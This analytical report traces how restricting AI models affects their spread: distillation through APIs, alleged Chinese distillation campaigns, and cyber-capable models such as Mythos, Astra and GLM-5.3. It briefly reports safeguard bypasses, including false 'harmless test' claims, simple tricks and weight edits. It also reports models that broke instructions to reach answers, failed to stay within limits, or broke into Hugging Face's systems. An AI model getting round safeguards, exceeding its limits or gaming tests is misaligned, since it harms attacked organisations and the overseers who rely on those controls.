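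DeepMind finished training Gopher, then probably the best language model in the world, in December 2020 but said nothing publicly about it until it published the paper in December 2021. Cottier estimated that the paper could have come out nine months sooner and that DeepMind waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. He estimated that OpenAI's similar delay with GPT-3 lasted four months. He thought both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, though he did not estimate by how much. The drawback of DeepMind's silence was that for a year nobody outside the company could examine Gopher or prepare for models like it. Silence also protects only new findings, and OpenAI had already shown that scaling worked.

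A cautious developer's best choice depends on whom it worries about. Keeping the weights private holds back people with little money, as it did with GPT-3, but only saying nothing about the model does much to delay well-funded rivals.

Some of the replication that people attribute to closed weights may come from publicity. OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2 and GPT-3 but showed the public what the models could do, and the people who then tried to copy them were responding to both. No one tried to copy Gopher in 2021, because no one outside DeepMind had heard of it.

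### How Alpaca copied a model through its API

When a developer sells a product built on a closed model, outsiders can distil the model by training their own on its answers. They don't see the weights, but every answer reflects a little of what the model learned in training.

Stanford University's Alpaca is the simplest well-documented example. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) explained in *Alpaca* that universities found it hard to study models that follow instructions because no freely available model came close to OpenAI's. The researchers started with the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, which could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a successor to GPT-3 that customers could use through the API, was good at following them.

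The researchers took 175 instructions with answers that people had written for an earlier project. They gave text-davinci-003 some of these as examples and asked it to write more. This produced 52,000 different instructions, each with an answer, for less than $500 in API fees, or about a cent per pair. They then trained LLaMA on the pairs, adjusting its weights so that it became more likely to produce the answers OpenAI's model had written. The training took three hours on eight A100 GPUs and cost less than $100.

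Five student authors compared answers from the two models without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test was small and the judges had built one of the models, so the near tie overstates Alpaca's quality. Alpaca invented facts more often than OpenAI's model, and named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it has not been since 1974. Its answers were short because OpenAI's were short. The students had mainly copied how a helpful model responds to instructions. Most of Alpaca's knowledge of the world came from Meta's training run, which had cost far more than $600.

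Taori and colleagues limited Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. But OpenAI had no technical means of enforcing the rule on people who had already collected the output. Taori and colleagues published their data and method, reasoning that once others knew the method, releasing the rest added little risk. EleutherAI had made the same argument about the GPT-3 paper. Taori and colleagues soon took down Alpaca's public demonstration because of its cost and the weakness of its content filters.

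According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, saw such cheap copying as a threat to companies like OpenAI and expected similar projects. By 2026 such companies were complaining of copying on a scale thousands of times larger.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Anthropic made a more detailed accusation a year later in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), saying that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek.

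Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It said that the laboratories had bought access from resellers who each ran thousands of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. It identified the laboratories from internet addresses, shared payment methods and account details that matched the public profiles of their staff. In some prompts, the laboratories asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. In others, they asked it to grade answers, as reward models had done when DeepSeek trained R1.

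In September 2026 Anthropic published a longer report that named seven laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) collected the company's figures for five of them. The figures cover different periods, so they cannot be compared directly.

| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
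| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The Alibaba campaign targeted Claude's reasoning, a kind of output that developers have tried to hide since o1. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba used a fixed instruction in every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and that Alibaba then trained several Qwen models on the text. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding some of its customers' questions to Claude and presenting the replies as Kimi's, about 300,000 times in ten days.

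The American government took the companies' side on 8 September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI jointly issued a warning titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and called distillation the "core" of their strategy. On 30 September OpenAI said it had broken up a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The campaign involved more than 15,000 users, and OpenAI linked a central group of them to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

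China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", and Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

No court has tested the accusations, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the logs behind them. But both companies can see who uses their systems, and they described similar methods. Chinese laboratories probably collected American models' output on a large scale, though it is much less certain what they gained from it.

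### How much of the performance came from copying

Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities they extracted from American models. The security agencies used a stronger word, "core". Neither Anthropic nor the agencies gave a measurement, and EconoTimes pointed out that the disclosures do not show how large a role distillation plays in Chinese AI.

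Both also had reasons to favour a high estimate. Anthropic supports export controls on chips and argued that outsiders had wrongly taken China's rapid progress as a sign that the controls were failing. If the progress came from copying, the controls look more effective.

The dates in the agencies' evidence on DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and its base model, V3. But OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, almost seven months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may mean later updates of the two models, but copying GPT-5 cannot explain the performance of the original R1, which started the argument. For Moonshot, they list the smaller GPT-OSS model, which OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence.

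The number of exchanges gives a rough idea of what copying could achieve. The 150,000 that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek are about three times Alpaca's dataset, and a fifth of the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek reported using in one stage of R1's training. That is enough to teach a strong model a new behavior. Alibaba's total of 151 million exchanges would contain about 150 billion tokens if each averaged 1,000, though that average could easily be wrong by several times. That is half as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Meta was already training small models on a trillion tokens in 2023.

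Distillation therefore could not have replaced the main training run, in which a model learns most of its language and knowledge. It can shorten the later stages, where developers teach a model to reason, use tools and write code, because they would otherwise have to design problems and pay for many experiments. Those stages account for much of the difference between a good model and a leading one. R1-Zero is evidence that a laboratory can complete them without copying, since by DeepSeek's account its mathematics score rose fivefold through training that relied only on automatic marking of its answers. The agencies answer that R1-Zero was built on V3, which DeepSeek had already trained on copied material. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing DeepSeek's data.

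The defences that Anthropic introduced in 2026 may provide a better test. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, the company said in October that new safeguards had cut the material distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. If Chinese progress depended mainly on copying, the next Chinese models should fall further behind. But the test is already compromised, because the laboratories may have switched to another company's models. The Information, citing anonymous sources, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose defences were looser. IBTimes UK noted that no public technical evidence supports this.

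### The API as a channel of spread

An API keeps the weights on the developer's machines, but customers can collect as many of the model's outputs as they can pay for. A competitor with a strong base model can train it effectively on those outputs, and since 2023 several companies have published base models far stronger than LLaMA.

A developer can narrow this channel, but doing so causes some problems for its customers. CNN Chile reported that Anthropic's measures forced some developers to update their software and blocked fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests. Anthropic said it had also given up significant revenue from the distillers. The security agencies recommended that companies quietly alter their answers to suspected copiers. An honest customer who looked suspicious would then get worse answers without being told why.

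Martindale noted that laboratories can bypass the developer by buying other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder to stop than direct copying. Anthropic expects attempts to get around its defences to continue indefinitely, with each side adapting to the other, and said that it had not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent one.

Distillation spreads capability further when the copier publishes its weights. A closed laboratory that distils Claude gains a better product, but an open one passes some of Claude's abilities to everyone who downloads its model, usually without Anthropic's safeguards. If the accusations are right, some of the most capable open models of 2026 got part of their ability from models whose developers had withheld the weights and sold access. A developer can therefore keep its weights secure and still fail to contain a capability.

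### Who could still replicate a leading model

By late 2022, when the leading companies had already moved beyond GPT-3, volunteers could train a model to match it. Cottier used the findings of Hoffmann's group to calculate that a 15-billion-parameter model trained on more text than GPT-3 could equal it with a third of the compute, for a little under $1 million on rented machines. EleutherAI's cluster could have trained such a model in about 108 days.

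Leading models have become much more expensive to train. The best-known low figure is DeepSeek's $5.6 million for training V3, the model it published shortly before R1. The NSA, CISA and the FBI call this figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data that DeepSeek allegedly copied, though they don't say what that cost was. The figure also covers only the final training run. Cottier's totals for GPT-3 and OPT-175B were about four times the cost of the final run, and the same ratio would put V3's computing cost at roughly $20 million, before salaries.

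BigScience's grant of about €3 million was meant to provide 3.9 × 10²³ operations. A training run at the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations, would take about 26 times as many and cost roughly €77 million at the same price per operation. GPUs have become more efficient since 2022, so the run would cost less today, but still far more than volunteers could raise.

Open developers also now ask for or receive far more resources than they once did. In 2025, the ATOM Project recommended 10,000 GPUs for each laboratory, about a hundred times what EleutherAI had. Even DeepSeek, the usual example of what a small team can do cheaply, raised about $7.4 billion in 2026. Cottier had expected, with considerable uncertainty, that by 2030 only large technology companies and states could afford the initial cost of the best models.

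Volunteers can therefore no longer replicate a leading model from scratch, and a single university probably can't either. Universities working together with a national supercomputer can still train a sound model, such as the Swiss 70-billion-parameter Apertus, but it will trail the best closed models. Small groups can do much more if they start from weights that someone else has paid for, as Stanford's students did with LLaMA and Hugging Face did with R1.

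## Models restricted over cyberattack risk in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because criminals and hostile states could use it for cyberattacks. OpenAI later limited parts of its strongest models on similar grounds. These are the clearest cases since GPT-2 of developers restricting access because of risk, so they are a better test than GPT-4 or o1 of how outsiders respond to caution.

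Both companies already kept their weights private. This time they restricted the API, which they normally sell to almost anyone in the countries they serve. A bank or government without access could therefore switch to another company's closed model as easily as to an open-weight one.

### Anthropic's terms for Mythos Preview

Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) and writing exploits (programs that use those flaws). Within a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

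Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic hoped to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

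On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it forecast that many other companies would have equally strong models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. It also wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general release.

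A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, which had waited two months for one. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), safeguards stopped ordinary users from hacking with it, while a small group of vetted defenders got Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. On 6 October Anthropic replaced the partnership with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

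### OpenAI's limits on Astra

In May, OpenAI limited GPT-5.5-Cyber, a cybersecurity model, to selected organisations. On 1 September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

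Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs scripts. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen those flaws in training, so it assembled 20 more recent ones. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws in the process. Experts who tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system also got working exploits from it.

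OpenAI planned to sell Astra widely but to give its advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name them. Fortune also reported that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. Vetting customers keeps some attackers out and creates a premium product, so commercial and safety motives overlap here, as they did with the GPT-3 API. But OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed a large training run until 28 August, which is hard to explain by commercial motives.

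According to Reuters, which cited the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its given limits in internal tests. The danger came more from the model's own behavior than from what its users might do. An outsider who replicated the model would have to solve the same problem.

### Who was left out, and what they built

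Governments and banks outside the United States objected mainly to waiting longer for access. Semafor's *OpenAI launches cybersecurity model to rival Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported in May that almost all the institutions with access to Mythos were American. It also reported that Anthropic refused access to European Union regulators and that OpenAI then offered them its own latest model. Three Japanese banks reportedly got Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The US government briefly used an export control order to restrict the newest versions, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. A foreign bank could reasonably conclude that its access depended on diplomacy as well as on its security.

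The closest thing to a replication came from the French company Mistral. *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, described Mistral's talks with European banks about its "answer" to Mythos. BNP Paribas, the largest bank in the eurozone, was helping to develop the model, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos*. The banks' lack of access to Mythos evidently helped to create this demand. But Mistral had been working with banks on finding flaws before Mythos appeared, the report of its plans relies on unnamed sources, and nobody has said that the weights will be public.

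Other companies mainly used Mythos as a comparison for their own systems. The founder of the Chinese security company 360 called its new system "China's version of Mythos", and Japan's Sakana AI claimed its system performed at the same level as Mythos Preview. Neither company is known to have built its system because Anthropic restricted Mythos, or to have published the system's weights.

No developer is known to have named the limits on Mythos or Astra as its reason for building an open-weight counterpart, but commentators did use the limits to argue for open models. After India's government asked for access, the Indian Express opinion article *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* argued that India should run open models instead of relying for its security on a model that American foreign policy could take away. Such models already existed because Chinese and American companies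 were publishing them for other reasons, whereas in 2019 two students had to make their own copy of GPT-2.

Some independent observers thought the restriction sensible. Willison, who often defends open models, said that limiting Mythos to security researchers sounded necessary to him.

### Could open models already do the work?

Within weeks of the announcement, two security companies tested how much of what Anthropic had showcased other models could reproduce. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Stanislav Fort of AISLE gave a range of models the pieces of code in which Mythos had found its published flaws. All eight models he tested on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system recognised it, including the smaller of OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models. The larger GPT-OSS model worked out the whole published attack on the OpenBSD flaw in one run, while Alibaba's Qwen3 32B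 judged the faulty code to be safe. The other company, Vidoc, tested two closed models. One found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and the other in none.

These tests are weaker evidence about Mythos than the headlines suggested. Fort showed the models the faulty passage, whereas Mythos had to find it in a very large body of code, so he tested diagnosis more than search. AISLE also runs its own AI-assisted search for flaws and has an interest in showing that this does not require an exclusive model. A third test used code that looks faulty but is safe. Of 13 Anthropic models, only one clearly passed and two came close. Recognising real flaws is not enough, because a model that reports flaws everywhere will include the real ones but leave people to separate them from the false alarms.

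The security company Semgrep measured both kinds of error in June, when Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2. It used the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of reported flaws that are real and R is the share of real flaws that the model reports. On a common type of flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user may see a record, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and the best Claude model tested scored 37%. GLM-5.2 cost about $0.17 per flaw found, roughly an eighth as much as the leading closed models.

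Semgrep did not test Mythos, and its co-founder Drew Dennison warned SC Media against reading too much into the result. He said Mythos stood out for turning suspected flaws into working exploits in large numbers, and that "Nothing open-weight is close to that."

### AISI's estimate of the gap

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For each, AISI looked for the closed models it matched on cyber capability and counted the months between their release dates.

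They used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a technically minded beginner could solve to problems that usually require a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a set of simulated company networks that a model had to break into by itself. The main network takes 32 steps to break into, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

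| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | Matches Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Matches Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| Simulated network attack | Matches Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | Falls short of Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI concluded that the two models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The seven-month figure applies to GLM-5.2. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking, so its lag there must be more than seven months. AISI gave the network results less weight than the short-task results because it had fewer of them, and the simulated networks had no human defenders.

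The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker or defender with a fixed budget could make about 45 attempts with the open model for each one with the closed model, which matters when one success is enough.

AISI attached two warnings to its estimate. The first was that it had tested only cyber skills, so the results could not support conclusions about other abilities. Wider tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) support the first warning. CAISI also put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, about four months behind, but judged its overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. AISI's second warning was that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps it had ever measured in April, and that the lag behind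 earlier models could not predict how soon open models would match those two.

### GLM-5.3

The first evidence on that question suggested a wide gap. AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, and The Decoder reported that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, according to CAISI. That was well ahead of GLM-5.2, but the leading American models averaged 76.2%.

On 14 August Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). During that time it ran safety tests with vetted security partners, and then it let anyone download the model. Zhipu shared some of Anthropic's worry but responded differently, with a very short staged release.

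Anthropic tested the published GLM-5.3 model and reported the results in September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is too small to show which model is better. On a harder test that Anthropic ran itself, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had done so in none. A smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned two publicly known flaws into a working exploit after eight hours of computing, which cost $20.40, and 20 minutes of a person's attention.

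Simple tricks got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests, but none worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic's researchers could also alter the weights so that the model refused less while keeping most of its ordinary abilities.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu and favours restrictions on China, so its alarm needs checking. CAISI independently found that GLM-5.3 is the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The near tie with Mythos Preview is less certain because ExploitBench uses flaws that are already public, which had led OpenAI to distrust its own perfect score. Irregular, an AI security company, similarly objected that models can do well on such tests by remembering published code. In Irregular's evaluation, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 3 of 13 attack scenarios, and in separate tests it broke instructions to reach correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026,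 *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

If GLM-5.3 did roughly match Mythos Preview, an open-weight model caught up less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic had predicted in June that rivals would need another 6 to 12 months. But OpenAI was about to release Astra by the time the weights appeared, so GLM-5.3 would have matched the best model from April while still trailing the best one in September.

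### Compared with GPT-2

The evidence of danger was much stronger in 2026 than it had been for GPT-2. OpenAI had mostly guessed at GPT-2's dangers, whereas Anthropic could point to flaws in widely used software that the makers then repaired. AISI also confirmed that Mythos could take over a small, weakly defended simulated company network. Sceptics disputed how much this mattered. The Indian Express article argued that many of the flaws could not be exploited in practice, and that most successful attacks use known, unpatched flaws.

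Anthropic published less that would help others copy its model than OpenAI had with GPT-2. The GPT-2 paper described a design that students could follow, whereas the Glasswing announcement gives test scores and describes repaired flaws but includes no training recipe. For flaws still awaiting repair, Anthropic published only a cryptographic fingerprint, which lets it prove later what it had found without revealing it now. But it also explained that the model's cyber skills came from its general strength at coding and reasoning. Every leading developer was already trying to improve those, so rivals could develop similar skills without knowing any secret about hacking.

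Copying also cost far more than in 2019, when two students did it with donated computing. Zhipu is a listed company that had already released a series of open models, and it may have had help from American ones. The exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to Zhipu took place in June and July, after Fable 5 went on sale and before GLM-5.3 appeared. Researchers at the security company Graphistry also suggested that GLM-5.2 was distilled from American models. Nobody has proved this, and Zhipu did not respond when Axios asked about it. Nothing public shows that Zhipu's models gained hacking skills this way. Still, limiting Mythos Preview to a few partners could keep such outputs from competitors only until Anthropic sold a similar model to everyone.

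Defenders did far more with the delay than in 2019, when OpenAI's partners studied text that few people were misusing. By early June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Anthropic said the hard part was now checking each flaw, telling the software's makers and distributing a repair, which people still had to do.

In October 2026 some of those repairs proved too slow. Security teams using OpenAI's and Google's models found two severe flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites whose language can be identified from outside. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that volunteers did much of the repair work and that details leaked before they had finished. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, then detected millions of attempts to use the flaws, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84*. Several governments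 took sites offline. The head start given to about 200 organisations had not covered PHP, which small teams maintain for all its users.

Closed access also failed to stop some attackers. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) cites a report that hackers had largely automated attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America with models from Anthropic, Moonshot and Elon Musk's AI company. The hackers got past some safeguards by telling the models they were in a harmless test.

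Nathan Lambert, who had launched the ATOM Project, argued in the autumn that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been "fine", because little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. After the October attacks, he largely stood by this claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) but admitted he was nervous. He still expected an acceleration of existing trouble more than a new kind of disaster, and pointed out that an attacker needs several things to go right besides finding a flaw.

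The release of GLM-5.3 only partly shows what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos's weights in April, because defenders had by then spent almost five months repairing software with Mythos. Attackers with the same abilities in April would have found many more of those flaws unrepaired. Defenders would also have had the weights, including those Anthropic turned away, and some of them can use such a model well. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

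## Whether withholding spreads capability further than release would

Anyone could download GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Some people think a gap like this proves that restricting a model prompts others to publish an equivalent. Others think the restriction gave companies nearly five months to repair their software. Still others think Zhipu would have published its model at about the same time whatever Anthropic did.

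### Three positions

Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities gives the clearest account of how withholding a model could end up spreading its capability. He called it reactive diffusion when developers spread a capability by publishing because others withhold. In his account, researchers and small companies become frustrated that they cannot use the best models. A richer developer that can match those models then publishes its own, out of generosity or because their complaints persuade it. Cottier saw this pattern in OPT-175B and BLOOM, whose makers objected to restricted access when they announced the models.

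People who think withholding spreads capability further can point both to the copies, which lack the original developer's monitoring, and to the other things their makers often go on to build. Leahy, for example, copied GPT-2 and then founded EleutherAI. Clark suspected that GPT-2 would have had fewer imitators if it had been open.

Losing access without warning can also make open weights more attractive. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) reports that Zhipu's publicity for GLM-5.2 focused more on the June interruption to Anthropic's Fable 5 than on test scores. A customer who holds the weights can keep running the model "no matter which government or company changes its mind". This is one little-known outlet's interpretation, and the interruption explains Zhipu's advertising better than its decision to build the model. Anthropic had been selling Fable 5 for less than a week when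 the interruption began, so Zhipu must have trained GLM-5.2 before then.

When OpenAI argued for delay in 2019, it hoped only to gain some time for discussion. Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, made a broader case in *Structured access* (2022). He argued that instead of publishing a model or locking it away, a developer can offer "controlled, arm's length interactions", which let people benefit from the model without being able to alter it. The developer can loosen the terms later if the model turns out to be safe.

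The value of the extra time depends on what defenders can do with it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked when publishing a discovery helps attackers more than defenders. They thought it depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they have the skill to use it, and whether defenders can find a remedy and get it to everyone who needs it. Software makers can usually fix a flaw by issuing a patch, but there is no equivalent fix for people's readiness to believe fake news. This helps explain why Anthropic's partners did more with their extra months than OpenAI's had.

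People who think one developer's release decision matters little can point to how GPT-3's abilities spread among companies. Cottier identified nine other comparable models built within about two years of the GPT-3 paper, and none appeared to be an explicit attempt to copy it. Their developers made small changes to existing methods and got results as good or better, an approach Cottier calls incremental research. Leahy and OpenAI had both expected capabilities to spread eventually.

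But none of those nine developers made its weights widely available. Incremental research gave more companies the capability, and the public still had to wait for someone to publish weights.

The belief that a capability will spread anyway is consistent with thinking a few months' delay is useful, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim that withholding caused the spread. EleutherAI's arguments came close to combining those last two views. The claim that withholding backfires also needs the most evidence, because an open replication would have to reach more people than the original model would have if released. Whether it does depends heavily on how long the replication takes.

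### How long the open models took

Meta announced OPT-175B 23 months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Rethink Priorities counted OPT-175B as the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, meaning a model trained from scratch with the same design and scores within 2% of the original's. Cottier later doubted that OPT-175B was good enough to qualify, so replication may have taken longer than 23 months.

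DeepMind needed only seven months to produce Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, and kept it private. Several other companies had comparable models during 2021. So the public waited a long time for such a model partly because it was difficult to train and partly because nobody who had trained one was willing to publish it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, identifies DeepSeek-V2 as the first open model to match GPT-4, about 14 months after GPT-4's launch. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 on Epoch's index, and GPT-4 scored 126. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, and identifies the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 as the first match instead, also more than a year after GPT-4's launch. Neither DeepSeek nor Meta presented its model as a copy of GPT-4.

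The interval then shortened. DeepSeek-R1 appeared four months after OpenAI's o1, although on WeirdML it still did not fully catch up.

| What open models had to match | First open match | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, for approved researchers | 23 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2 | About 14 months |
| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 months |
| Best closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | Average for open-weight models | 3.5 months |
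| Best closed models, January to May 2026 | Average for open-weight models | 4 months |

The averages in the table come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For the earlier period, Epoch compared the best closed and open-weight scores to date and measured how long open models took to reach a level closed models had already reached. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which Epoch rounds to three in its headline. The average is short even though it includes GPT-4's long gap, because the gap sometimes closed completely. In the summer of 2024, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model matched the score of the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

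For 2026, Epoch AI used a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag was the number of days since that date. It averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch's result depends heavily on what counts as "significantly better". Because the scores are estimates, Epoch repeatedly drew new random samples from its test results and recalculated every model's score. It treated an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, even if it scored lower in all the others.

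Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it appeared in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5. Both estimates could be wrong by several points, so the lenient rule may treat the two models as level even though Gemini scored higher. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag was six months instead of four. Epoch calls the 2026 lag slightly larger than the earlier one, but such a small increase is hard to interpret because the method changed.

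A newer count in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed leaders on 3 December 2026 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. On these figures, the best open-weight models still trail by months, as they have since 2024, rather than by the nearly two years between GPT-3 and OPT-175B.

### What the scores miss

Epoch AI warns that its 2026 figure probably understates the gap, for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, possibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. Epoch can also only include models that enough people have tested in public, and the leading companies do not always release their best models. Such a comparison can miss models like Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use that spring.

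In a comparison across 17 benchmarks published in 2026, open models were four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Some of that difference may arise because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

Open-weight models also lag further behind on unusual tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can reason from photographs about assembling IKEA furniture, a task few developers are likely to have trained for. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also found a longer lag on cyber tests than Epoch's general average.

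When closed models improve quickly, an open model can be only a few months behind and still be much worse than the best closed model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, with both scoring about 51 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By then Claude Fable 5 scored 60. In November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on a revised version of that index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

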